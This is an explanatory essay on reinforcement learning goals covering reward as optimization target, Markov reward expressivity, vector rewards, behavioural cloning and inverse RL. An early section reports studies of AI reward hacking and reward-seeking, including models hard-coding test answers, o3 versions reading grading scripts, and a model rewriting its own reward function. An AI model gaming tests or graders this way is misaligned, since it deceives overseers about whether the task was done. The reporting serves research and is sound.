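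The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees. He argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments to settle the dispute. His case looks strongest for agents that plan. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward is clearly using reward to decide, and the bird in the corridors did this at every step. For such agents, Turner's claim seems wrong, or at least much less interesting.

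Some of the disagreement is about words. Nobody in the dispute denies that a training algorithm searches for behaviour that gets high reward. The trained network may or may not represent reward when it acts. "Reinforcement learning agents maximise reward" can refer to the algorithm's search or to the network representing reward, and people switch between the two meanings.

### Models that aim at the score

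By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning often "reward hacked", for example by writing a program that contained the expected test answers instead of doing the job. Many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. Turner replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that these models were finding unintended ways to pass the tests, which is different from pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. Claude rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

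Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, which assumed that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was, just as people love their friends before they hear about dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. If the model then produces thoughts about reward while doing a task, training can reinforce them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. A system would count against this prediction only if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time when the two clearly conflicted, and also tried to influence the reward signal.

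Evidence from 2026 makes the broad form of Turner's original position harder to defend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, studied what they call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for two versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, these versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Some versions of o3 frequently searched for the grading script and read it.

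Models don't always write such reasoning down. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also cites work by Anthropic in which unspoken reasoning about graders became more common over training. When the researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and got less reward, which suggests that the representation was helping to produce the behaviour.

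None of this meets Turner's strict test. A model could study its grader because it wants a high score, or because it has learned that graders are the best guide to what a vague instruction means. The figures of 30–42% come from tests built to bring the behaviour out, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The method in the two titles gives better evidence about the cause. If researchers give a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards and its behaviour changes to match, those beliefs must be affecting what it does. But this wouldn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake.

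An AI might also want something closely related to its score rather than the score itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an AI could try to get each of its actions reinforced, or could try to get people to deploy it, whatever its reward. The second kind of AI would resemble an animal that actually wants descendants, and evolution has hardly ever produced such an animal.

So a training criterion, or something close to it, can become one of an agent's aims. This means it's a bad argument to say that training won't produce reward-seekers because evolution didn't produce fitness maximisers. But it doesn't support the claim that a learner needs one fixed objective, because the o3 models also kept doing many things unrelated to graders.

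### Where the analogy fails

The argument from evolution to language models is a bad one, partly because a deer can't find out about inclusive fitness. No animal, humans included, had the concept until the last two centuries, so none could have aimed at it. A language model, by contrast, can read about its training, and sometimes it can open the file with the grading rules.

Evolution also differs from training in that it acts on genes, and an animal then has to learn most of what it wants. *Two notions of a goal* argues that this makes the evolutionary comparison unhelpful. People are born with very few specific aims, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. Training changes the network that acts, as experience changes a brain, so it might be closer to one person's lifetime of learning than to evolution. Reward-seeking then seems less strange, since some people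 do pursue pleasure for its own sake. Turner even grants that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over a slice that gave them no pleasure.

Training also uses more information than natural selection does. Natural selection depends only on how many members of a lineage survive and breed. Most training methods for neural networks calculate or estimate how a small change to each internal number would affect the score, then adjust millions or billions of these numbers at once. This makes training a much faster search, and it may leave less room for the crude substitutes that evolution had to rely on, such as a taste for sugar. But the CoinRun agent was trained this way and still learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin.

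Finally, a training criterion has an owner, who can see from the results that the agent has learned the wrong thing and change the training, for example by moving the coin. Nobody chose reproduction rate, which is biologists' term for the outcome when some lineages grow faster than others, and nobody is there to correct it when it favours tall trees over a thriving forest.

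## Whether one number can express every goal

Anyone who trains a machine has to choose a measure of success, and standard reinforcement learning allows only one number per step. That is a serious restriction if some goals can't be expressed as one number.

The argument that one number can express every goal has four steps. First, having a goal means preferring some outcomes to others. Second, a rational agent's preferences follow a few simple rules. Third, one number can represent any preferences that follow those rules, so that the agent always prefers whatever has the higher expected number. Fourth, an agent that gets good enough at maximising its number will become intelligent, because doing so requires intelligence. Only the third step is a theorem, and the others are open to dispute.

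### From preferences to a number

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. Its four axioms concern an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires someone who prefers a fresh loaf to a stale one, and a stale one to no bread, to prefer a fresh loaf to no bread. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is combined with the same chance of the same third outcome. Someone who prefers a fresh loaf to a stale one must also prefer a coin toss between a fresh loaf and a cake to a coin toss between a stale loaf and a cake. Continuity requires that some chance of a fresh loaf, with no bread otherwise, is exactly as good to that person as a stale loaf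 for certain.

The numbers come from the break-even points. The fresh loaf gets 10 and no bread gets 0. If a woman finds a 60% chance of the fresh loaf, with no bread otherwise, exactly as good as the stale loaf, the stale loaf gets 6. Independence lets her swap the stale loaf for that 60% chance inside more complicated lotteries, so she can compare any two lotteries by their overall chances of the fresh loaf.

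The numbers 10 and 0 were arbitrary. With 110 and 100, the stale loaf would get 106 and all her choices would stay the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards combine and which behaviour ranks highest.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people break the axioms fairly often. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This seems right, since a person can pursue a coherent goal badly. But it also means that inconsistent choices can't refute the hypothesis.

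### Rewards that add up

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can assign a number to a whole sequence of events, whereas Sutton's reward hypothesis is about rewards that arrive step by step and add up.

If a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough. The reward for each step is the amount it adds to the utility of the sequence. If the utility was 12 before the step and 15 after it, the reward is 3. But the agent and the person giving the rewards may be unable to remember the whole past. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

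Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences fit a Markov reward exactly when they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, called Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two possible futures after it. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step but not on the futures. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them or remove it, but can't reverse it. Utility then takes the form

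u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

which is the sum that reinforcement learners maximise, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose you prefer curry to fish for a single dinner, but prefer fish if you had curry the night before. For your preference to reverse this way, γ would have to be negative. Your tastes are reasonable and break none of the four older axioms, but no reward assigned to each dinner separately can express them.

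The remedy is to include last night's dinner in the description of tonight's situation. Similarly, the simulated bird that searched three corridors for worms got a reward for each action that depended on how long ago it had last taken that action. So the fifth axiom looks more like a condition on how much the description of each step includes than a rule of rationality.

### A task with no Markov reward

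In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that each of three kinds of task includes at least one, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express. In the first kind, a designer divides policies (rules that give an action for every state the learner can be in) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In the second, she ranks policies from excellent to terrible, perhaps leaving some unranked. In the third, she ranks particular sequences of states and actions, for example by asking the learner to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get halfway within twenty.

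A small example shows why. A warehouse machine alternates between a morning shift and an evening shift, and in each one it stacks boxes on the left or the right. The owner doesn't care which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both shifts. Suppose she gives it a reward of 3 for left and 1 for right in the morning, and 2 for left and 4 for right in the evening.

| Morning | Evening | Reward per day | Acceptable? |
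|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 5 | Yes |
| Right | Right | 5 | Yes |
| Left | Right | 7 | No |
| Right | Left | 3 | No |

The policy that earns the most is one she doesn't want, and no other choice of rewards would fix this. Let the morning rewards be a for left and b for right, and the evening rewards c for left and d for right. The matching policies earn a + c and b + d, and the mismatched policies earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d. If each matching policy earned more than each mismatched one, the matching pair would have the larger total, but the totals are equal. Discounting later rewards multiplies c and d by the same factor, so the proof still works.

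(Abel and colleagues use the mirror image, in which only the mismatched policies are acceptable. They also mention a machine on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.)

The owner can easily solve this by giving the machine a reward of 1 whenever it uses the same side as in the previous shift and 0 otherwise. The reward is still one number, but it now depends on the previous action. Bowling and colleagues likewise see the problem as a violation of the fifth axiom that a fuller description of the state can repair. Remembering one action takes little memory, but remembering the last twenty would mean keeping track of more than a million possible sequences. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason to study Markov rewards.

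She could also use two numbers and no memory. One reward would be +1 for left in the morning and −1 for left in the evening, the other would be the reverse, and she would reject any policy that makes either total negative. Both matching policies score zero on both rewards, while each mismatched policy scores −1 on one of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows more generally that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of policies, provided that each policy always takes the same action in the same state.

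These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues built small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But random sets are probably a poor guide to what people want from machines. Their paper also gives an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

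Abel and Ho later restate the theorem too strongly, as if every environment contained a task that no reward can express. In an environment with a single state, the owner can express any set of acceptable actions by giving a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest.

Markov rewards also can't simply be replaced with a more expressive language for goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one ranking of policies that a logic for statements about time can produce but Markov rewards can't, and another for which the reverse is true.

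### Goals about what doesn't happen

Defining a goal as a preference over outcomes excludes preferences about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Imagine two robots that never leave the ground floor of a building and behave identically there. In the basement, one would report a fire and the other would ignore it. An owner might well prefer the robot that would report the fire, but both robots earn the same reward under any reward function.

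Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce exactly the same history. That is reasonable when the robots can't reach the basement. But real owners can seldom be sure of this, and if there is even a tiny chance of a robot ending up there, an ordinary reward can distinguish between the two robots.

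Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, found a harder case in what they call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible for an agent. One example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A robot can satisfy it without ever going back, as long as it could. Two robots might see and do exactly the same things, but if a door has locked behind one of them and it can't return, only the other has followed the instruction. Skalse and Abate proved that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly for such a task. They also proved that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

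Their remedy, however, is a reward that depends on how the environment works as well as on the state and the action, and that reward is still a single number. So modal tasks don't show that a goal needs more than one number, though they do count against the idea that goals concern only what happens.

### Limits, averages and risk

The hospital that wanted short waits and little overtime had two schedules to choose from, A (20 minutes of waiting and 6 hours of overtime) and B (35 minutes and 2 hours). If the hospital decides that an hour of overtime is as bad as 3 minutes of waiting, the total for A is 20 + 18 = 38 and the total for B is 35 + 6 = 41, so it should choose A, which has the lower total. Here a weighted sum combines the two aims into one number.

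Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as a combination of several aims, then some weighted sum of the aims' separate rewards does too. A single reward therefore can't capture many ordinary ways of combining aims, such as judging a policy by whichever aim it serves worst, or improving one measure as far as possible while keeping another above a minimum.

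Suppose the hospital sets limits instead of weights, with an average wait of at most 30 minutes and average overtime of at most 5 hours. Schedule A breaks the overtime limit and B breaks the waiting limit. But if the manager tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, the expected wait is 27.5 minutes and the expected overtime is 4 hours, which meets both limits. No reward for each day's schedule can make the coin toss score higher than both A and B, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

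This hospital breaks the independence axiom because two equally unacceptable options become acceptable when it mixes them. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with limits on expected amounts don't always meet their definition of a goal. A critic could reply that the definition is too narrow, since people write such limits into contracts.

I think the answer depends on what the limit is for, and the report's hospital could mean either of two things.

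If the hospital cares about the averages that patients and staff experience over a month, a bonus on the last day for staying within both limits expresses the goal, provided someone has kept running totals. If it cares about the expected amounts, no reward can express the goal, even one that depends on the entire past.

Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Utility theory can easily represent a single choice like this by giving each extra dollar less value. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the certain sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707. Risk aversion is harder to represent when rewards add up over many steps. Skalse and Abate proved that, with ordinary discount factors, two Markov rewards that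 rank all conceivable sequences of events identically can differ only in their unit and zero point. An engineer therefore can't make a machine cautious about its total reward by rescoring the individual steps.

Bowling and colleagues describe a machine that gets 0 or 1 point by luck and then chooses whether to take another point. If it always takes the extra point, it averages 1.5, but its total varies. If it takes the extra point only after getting 0, its total is always 1. An owner who dislikes variation enough will prefer the steady total, but the machine can produce it only by remembering whether it got the first point. One number can express the owner's preference, but only if the reward takes that first result into account.

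In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate presented the multi-objective, risk-averse and modal cases as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. That claim seems too strong, because their proofs cover only Markov rewards and Sutton's wording doesn't mention that restriction.

Skalse and Abate also concede that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it the best one. An engineer can give a reward of 1 for the actions the policy would take and 0 for all others. But they want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy and need the reward to guide them among imperfect ones. This is a good reason, and it is also hard to see what use the simpler reward would be, since anyone who could write it would already know what the machine should do in every state.

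### Strict priorities

A courier who puts safety before everything else violates the continuity axiom. She would rather arrive late for certain than arrive early with any chance of a fatal crash, even one in a trillion, so there is no probability of a crash at which she would find the two options equally good.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) replaces the single number with an ordered list of utilities. It builds on a result by Melvin Hausner from the 1950s, which showed that such a list can represent preferences that satisfy the other three axioms. The agent compares the first entries and looks at the next ones only to break a tie. For the courier, the list has two entries, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. A route with a 99.9% chance of safety and an expected reward of 5 beats one with a 99.8% chance and an expected reward of 500.

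Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to decisions over time. They show that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, which isn't true when the designer sets limits on expected amounts.

A large penalty can often produce the same ranking as a strict priority. Suppose the courier has a fixed list of routes, any two of which either are equally safe or differ by at least 0.1 percentage points in their chance of a crash, and whose other rewards never differ by more than 1,000. Then a penalty of more than 1,000,000 for a crash ranks the routes just as a strict priority would. No fixed penalty is large enough only when the differences in risk can get smaller without limit. In that case a strict priority seems odd, because a courier who had one would give up any amount of punctuality for a one-in-a-trillion improvement in safety, and if staying at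 home were safer, she would never make a delivery. Most people who say that safety comes first probably mean that it has a very large weight. They may not know what the weight is, though, and an ordered list lets them avoid inventing one.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness may be the hardest axiom to defend. Someone choosing between becoming a teacher and a musician may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for teaching should settle the matter, but it may not. Bowling and colleagues mention the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 theory of utility without completeness and the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people can't compare, such as justice and mercy.

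Several utility functions together can describe such a person. For example, one might measure security and another creativity, and she would prefer one option to another only if it did better on both.

| Option | Security | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 4 |
| Teacher with a small bonus | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| Musician | 5 | 8 |

She prefers teaching with the bonus to teaching without it, but has no preference between music and either of them. Giving each option a single score can't reproduce this pattern, because music would have to score the same as both teaching options, and the one with the bonus has to score higher than the one without.

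The usual argument against gaps in preferences is that somebody could exploit them. She has the teaching job with the bonus and agrees to swap it for the musician's job, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Then she agrees to swap that for teaching without the bonus, for the same reason, so she has lost the bonus and got nothing for it.

But she can protect herself without filling the gap in her preferences if she refuses any option that is worse than one she has already given up. After the first swap, she turns down the plain teaching job. This rule makes her choice depend on her past, as the warehouse machine's reward did. The argument therefore shows that someone with such gaps needs to remember what she has given up and choose accordingly, but not that she has to compare security with creativity on one scale.

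A person choosing a career must still pick one, just as the courier must decide how to trade speed against safety. The need to decide shows that an agent will end up with one choice. But the agent can choose by habit, by tossing a coin or by asking somebody, and none of these methods requires it to have already scored its options with a single number.

### Whether reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues quote John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

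*Reward is enough* by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton makes the related claim that even a trivial reward can lead an agent to develop intelligence, because the reward is hard to maximise in a complex world. In one of its examples, an agent gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company.

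TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the claim is too vague to mean much and that the evidence for it is mostly repeated assertion. This criticism has some merit. An engineer can make almost any behaviour count as reward-maximising by rewarding exactly that behaviour, so it is easy to describe an ability as serving some reward. The interesting part of the hypothesis is that a simple reward would lead a learner to complex abilities within a reasonable time. The pebble story illustrates this but does not test it.

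*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) raises a more practical objection. A reward for finishing a long adventure game such as *Zelda* is easy to write, but the paper reports that no known method based on maximising reward breaks a problem of that size into manageable parts. It proposes abandoning reward functions altogether. The objection is compatible with the reward hypothesis, since one number can express a goal and still be nearly useless for finding out how to reach it, as it was for the robots that searched for a maze's exit.

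Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward might explain intelligence but reject the assumption that reward is a single number, or scalar. They want agents to receive a vector, a list of separate rewards, one for each thing that matters. Some readers thought nobody had assumed that reward was a scalar, but members of the group reply in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that the paper they were criticising defines it as one.

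Their best argument is that separate rewards make it easier to change one's mind about a trade-off. Suppose the hospital decides that an hour of overtime is as bad as 5 minutes of waiting, not 3. Schedule A's total rises from 38 to 50 and B's from 41 to 45, so the hospital should switch to B. A scheduling program that recorded waits and overtime separately can work this out immediately. A program that stored only the old totals can't, and has to learn again from new rewards. Separate rewards also let people see which trade-off the program made when something goes wrong, and correct it.

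They also argue from biology that no single reward could cover all of an animal's needs. Pain needs a response at once, while hunger can wait for hours, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a thirsty one. This argument is weaker. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and that hunger and thirst can be part of the state on which the number depends. The simulated agents that needed both food and water had such a reward. On this view, one number fails to express a drive only if the drive has the wrong form, such as a demand for "enough" of something on average, like the hospital's limits.

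The same paper does cite evidence that separate signals help with learning. Individual dopamine neurons seem to respond to errors about different features of a situation, instead of all carrying one signal. In complex, changing environments, artificial agents made of several competing "selves" have done better than agents with a single reward. But these findings are about how to learn well, and an agent that learns from ten signals could still have a goal that one number can express.

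An agent with a vector of rewards also needs a rule for turning them into a choice. Vamplew and colleagues recognise this and usually assume that the agent has a utility function over the separate rewards. If the resulting preferences satisfy the four axioms, a single number can represent them. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal rewards, as evolved animals have, but they think designing them is more practical.

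Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity to do so. They would give such an agent further rewards for safety and ethics, which helps only if somebody thinks of the right ones. An agent with separate rewards for round and flat pebbles would have a vector of rewards and be just as dangerous. The researchers themselves say that their approach wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system, but it offers a better chance to notice a bad trade-off and revise it.

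### When somebody writes the number

Every theorem above allows the number to be revised. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the number from preferences, so when the preferences change, the number changes too. If the woman who valued a stale loaf at 6 buys a toaster, she may value a stale loaf at 9 next month. Her choices within each month fit a utility function, but the function changes between months. Nobody had to write down the 6 in advance, because a baker could have worked it out by offering her gambles.

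The rewards can even change while the goal stays the same. Abel and Ho note that researchers typically treat goals as fixed, and give the example of someone training for a marathon who rewards herself for running faster than the day before. With that reward alone, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days. If she also penalises herself by the right amount for slowing down, the extra rewards and penalties cancel out over time, and the best way to train is the same as it was without them.

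A goal can become impossible to express as a reward if the reward has to be written before the environment is known. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them. A robot that must always be able to get back to where it started has this problem. Someone who visits the house first can find out which doors lock and penalise the robot for going through them, but someone who doesn't know which house the robot will be in can't write that penalty.

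## Learning from demonstrations: copying actions and inferring goals

Someone who can't write a reward for a robot may still be able to show it what to do. She can walk round the house, propping open the doors that lock, and give the robot a record of what she did. The robot might then copy her actions, which is called behavioural cloning. Or it might use inverse reinforcement learning to infer her goal, then find its own way to achieve it.

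### Copying and its loss

A learner that clones behaviour starts with a set of demonstrations, each listing the situations a person was in and what she did in each one. It searches for the policy that best predicts those actions, and a formula called the loss measures how far off its predictions are. The most basic loss that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe is an error rate, the share of steps at which the policy picks a different action from the person. Engineers often use the logarithmic loss instead, which suits policies that give a probability to each action:

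loss = sum over all recorded steps of log(1/p)

Here p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the person actually took. Suppose the woman who walks to work turned left at a corner. If the policy had given "left" a probability of 0.9, that corner adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

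The loss is a single number, and its formula stays the same throughout training, so a machine that learns only by copying people has a fixed scalar training criterion. Like Solomonoff's score for patterns, this criterion measures only how well the machine predicts. The formula has no term for the office, the bakery or arriving on time. A machine that copies a terrible driver perfectly has the lowest possible loss, and Foster and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator is any good.

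So people who insist that a learner needs a fixed measure of success are right about cloning if predicting what somebody else does counts as success, though most of them probably meant something else.

### One wrong turn

Suppose the woman's usual walk has 100 steps, and the machine has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong while it is on her route. If a mistake didn't affect later steps, the machine would average one mistake per walk. But a wrong turn takes it into a street that isn't in the records, where it has nothing to copy. If it gets every step wrong from then on, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

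Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved for the worst case:

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound on the extra penalty is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total penalty over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. It can't be tightened in general, because in some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of the number of steps.

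Their remedy, called DAgger, has the demonstrator correct the learner's mistakes. The learner trains on her demonstrations and then acts on its own. She marks what she would have done in each situation it reached, including those she would never have reached herself. The learner adds these answers to its data, retrains, and tries again. In the walking example, the woman follows the machine down the wrong street and points the way back.

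For a learner with an error rate of ε in the situations it gets into itself, the bound is

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If she can get back on course almost at once, u is about 1 and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. (The guarantee for DAgger adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.) If a wrong turn leads off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the corrections gain nothing.

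The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two 1% error rates aren't equally hard to achieve. A learner may need to know far more to be right 99% of the time on unfamiliar streets than on the usual route. DAgger also requires the demonstrator to keep answering questions. Still, Ross and colleagues found that it beat earlier methods at driving in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a human expert answering, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program answering.

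### A kinder analysis of copying

For years researchers took the T² bound to mean that cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this conclusion came partly from how people had analysed cloning. Until they first disagree, the machine and the woman have faced the same situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere on a walk is the same whether she or the machine leads. A learner can therefore estimate that chance from her walks alone. If they agree throughout 99% of walks, the machine loses at most 1% of the reward at stake, however long the walk is.

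For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss guarantees

lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

R is the maximum reward for one run, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a maximum reward of 100, a million policies and a 5% chance of failure, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most about 10, and 14,000 guarantee a loss of at most about 1.

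The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, but R can depend on it. If every step can earn up to 1 point, doubling the length of the task doubles R, and the learner needs twice as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The older analysis required four times as many. The improvement depends on the learner sharing rules across steps, as most modern systems do. A learner with a separate rule for every step can still need four times as many.

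People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the length of the task, and in the worst case her corrections don't help. Foster and colleagues show that the number can grow more slowly when no single action, good or bad, changes the total reward much.

They also describe problems where corrections help a lot. Suppose the woman picks her first street by a complicated mixture of mood and weather. A learner with only the records has to master that pattern, because if it takes a street she wouldn't have picked, it ends up somewhere the records don't cover. With corrections, it can take the wrong street and learn how to get back on course from the next corner.

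In experiments with a simulated walking stick figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, longer runs did not make the clones noticeably worse relative to the expert. The clones did get worse on longer runs of a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated expert. But the expert in every experiment was a neural network with the same architecture as the clone, so some setting of the clone's internal numbers would have matched the expert exactly. There is no such guarantee when the expert is a person, and without it the bound can again depend on the length of the task. The result seems encouraging for copying, though more clearly when the expert is a machine than when it is a person.

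### Imitators that can't start again

These guarantees assume that the learner can start over many times. A car crashed in training can be replaced, but a program that insults a client can't restart the relationship. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption and let the imitator learn while it works, without resets.

Their imitator keeps a collection of models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted her so far. At every step it gives each action the *lowest* probability assigned by any model with substantial weight. Suppose three such models predict that she will go right with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and left with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The imitator goes right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to choose. The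 more the models' predictions differ, the more often it asks.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of the imitator asking the demonstrator falls towards zero, and that with high probability the imitator's choices approach the demonstrator's. They also proved that an event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. This is attractive because the imitator can avoid the disasters the demonstrator avoids without anyone having to list them in advance or explain the reasons to it.

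The guarantee is extremely weak, though. With two possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of 0.001 on the correct model, and a threshold for consulting models (α) of 0.00001, the bound drops below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than one in 10 to the power of about 34 million. The method can do much better than this bound guarantees. In a toy example, an imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients over 32,768 time steps. Across 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

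The proofs also assume that one of the imitator's models of the demonstrator is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. An imitator this faithful also has no reason to do better than the person it copies. If the bakery moved, the imitator would keep walking past the old shop unless it happened to ask the demonstrator.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

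Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to handle the move. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner knows how actions change the situation and what the person does, and has to find a reward that makes her behaviour the best available. In each situation, the action she takes must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in this form:

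Σ P(s′ | s, her action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, any other action) × V(s′)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is a possible next situation, and V(s′) is the reward she can expect from s′ onward.

Too many rewards pass this test. Suppose the woman wants to save time but values a bakery visit at b minutes. Her 8-minute route beats the 5-minute one whenever b is more than 3, so values of 4, 5 and 500 all explain her walks. A reward of zero for everything also passes, because then no route is better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. Here, that rule makes b as large as the designer allows, so the designer's limit would determine the learner's estimate of how much she values the bakery.

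Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a machine can perform about as well as she does by her own standard without resolving the ambiguity. Suppose her reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes walked and bakery visits, with unknown weights. A machine that matches her averages of 8 minutes and one visit per morning earns the same total as she does, whatever the weights are. This works well while the town stays the same, but if the bakery moves ten minutes away, the machine needs the weights to decide whether the trip is still worthwhile.

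### What three mornings reveal

A learner can also keep several goals in mind and weigh the evidence for each. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge about which rewards are plausible with the evidence of what a person does:

P(goal given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given goal) × P(goal)

To use this, the learner needs a model of how likely each goal makes each action. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, a single odd morning could rule out the right goal for good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a softer rule:

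P(route) = e^(reward of route) / (sum of e^(reward) over all routes)

The model gives routes with equal rewards equal probabilities, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Ziebart and colleagues derived this rule by requiring the model to match the averages of the person's route features, such as minutes and visits, and otherwise to favour no route over another.

Suppose the machine considers only two goals for the woman. Under goal A, she only wants to arrive soon. Under goal B, she also values a bakery visit as much as saving 5 minutes. Suppose each minute saved is worth 0.5 units of reward. This number sets how strongly a difference between routes affects her choices.

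| Goal | Value of 5-minute route | Value of 8-minute route | Probability of 8-minute route |
|---|---|---|---|
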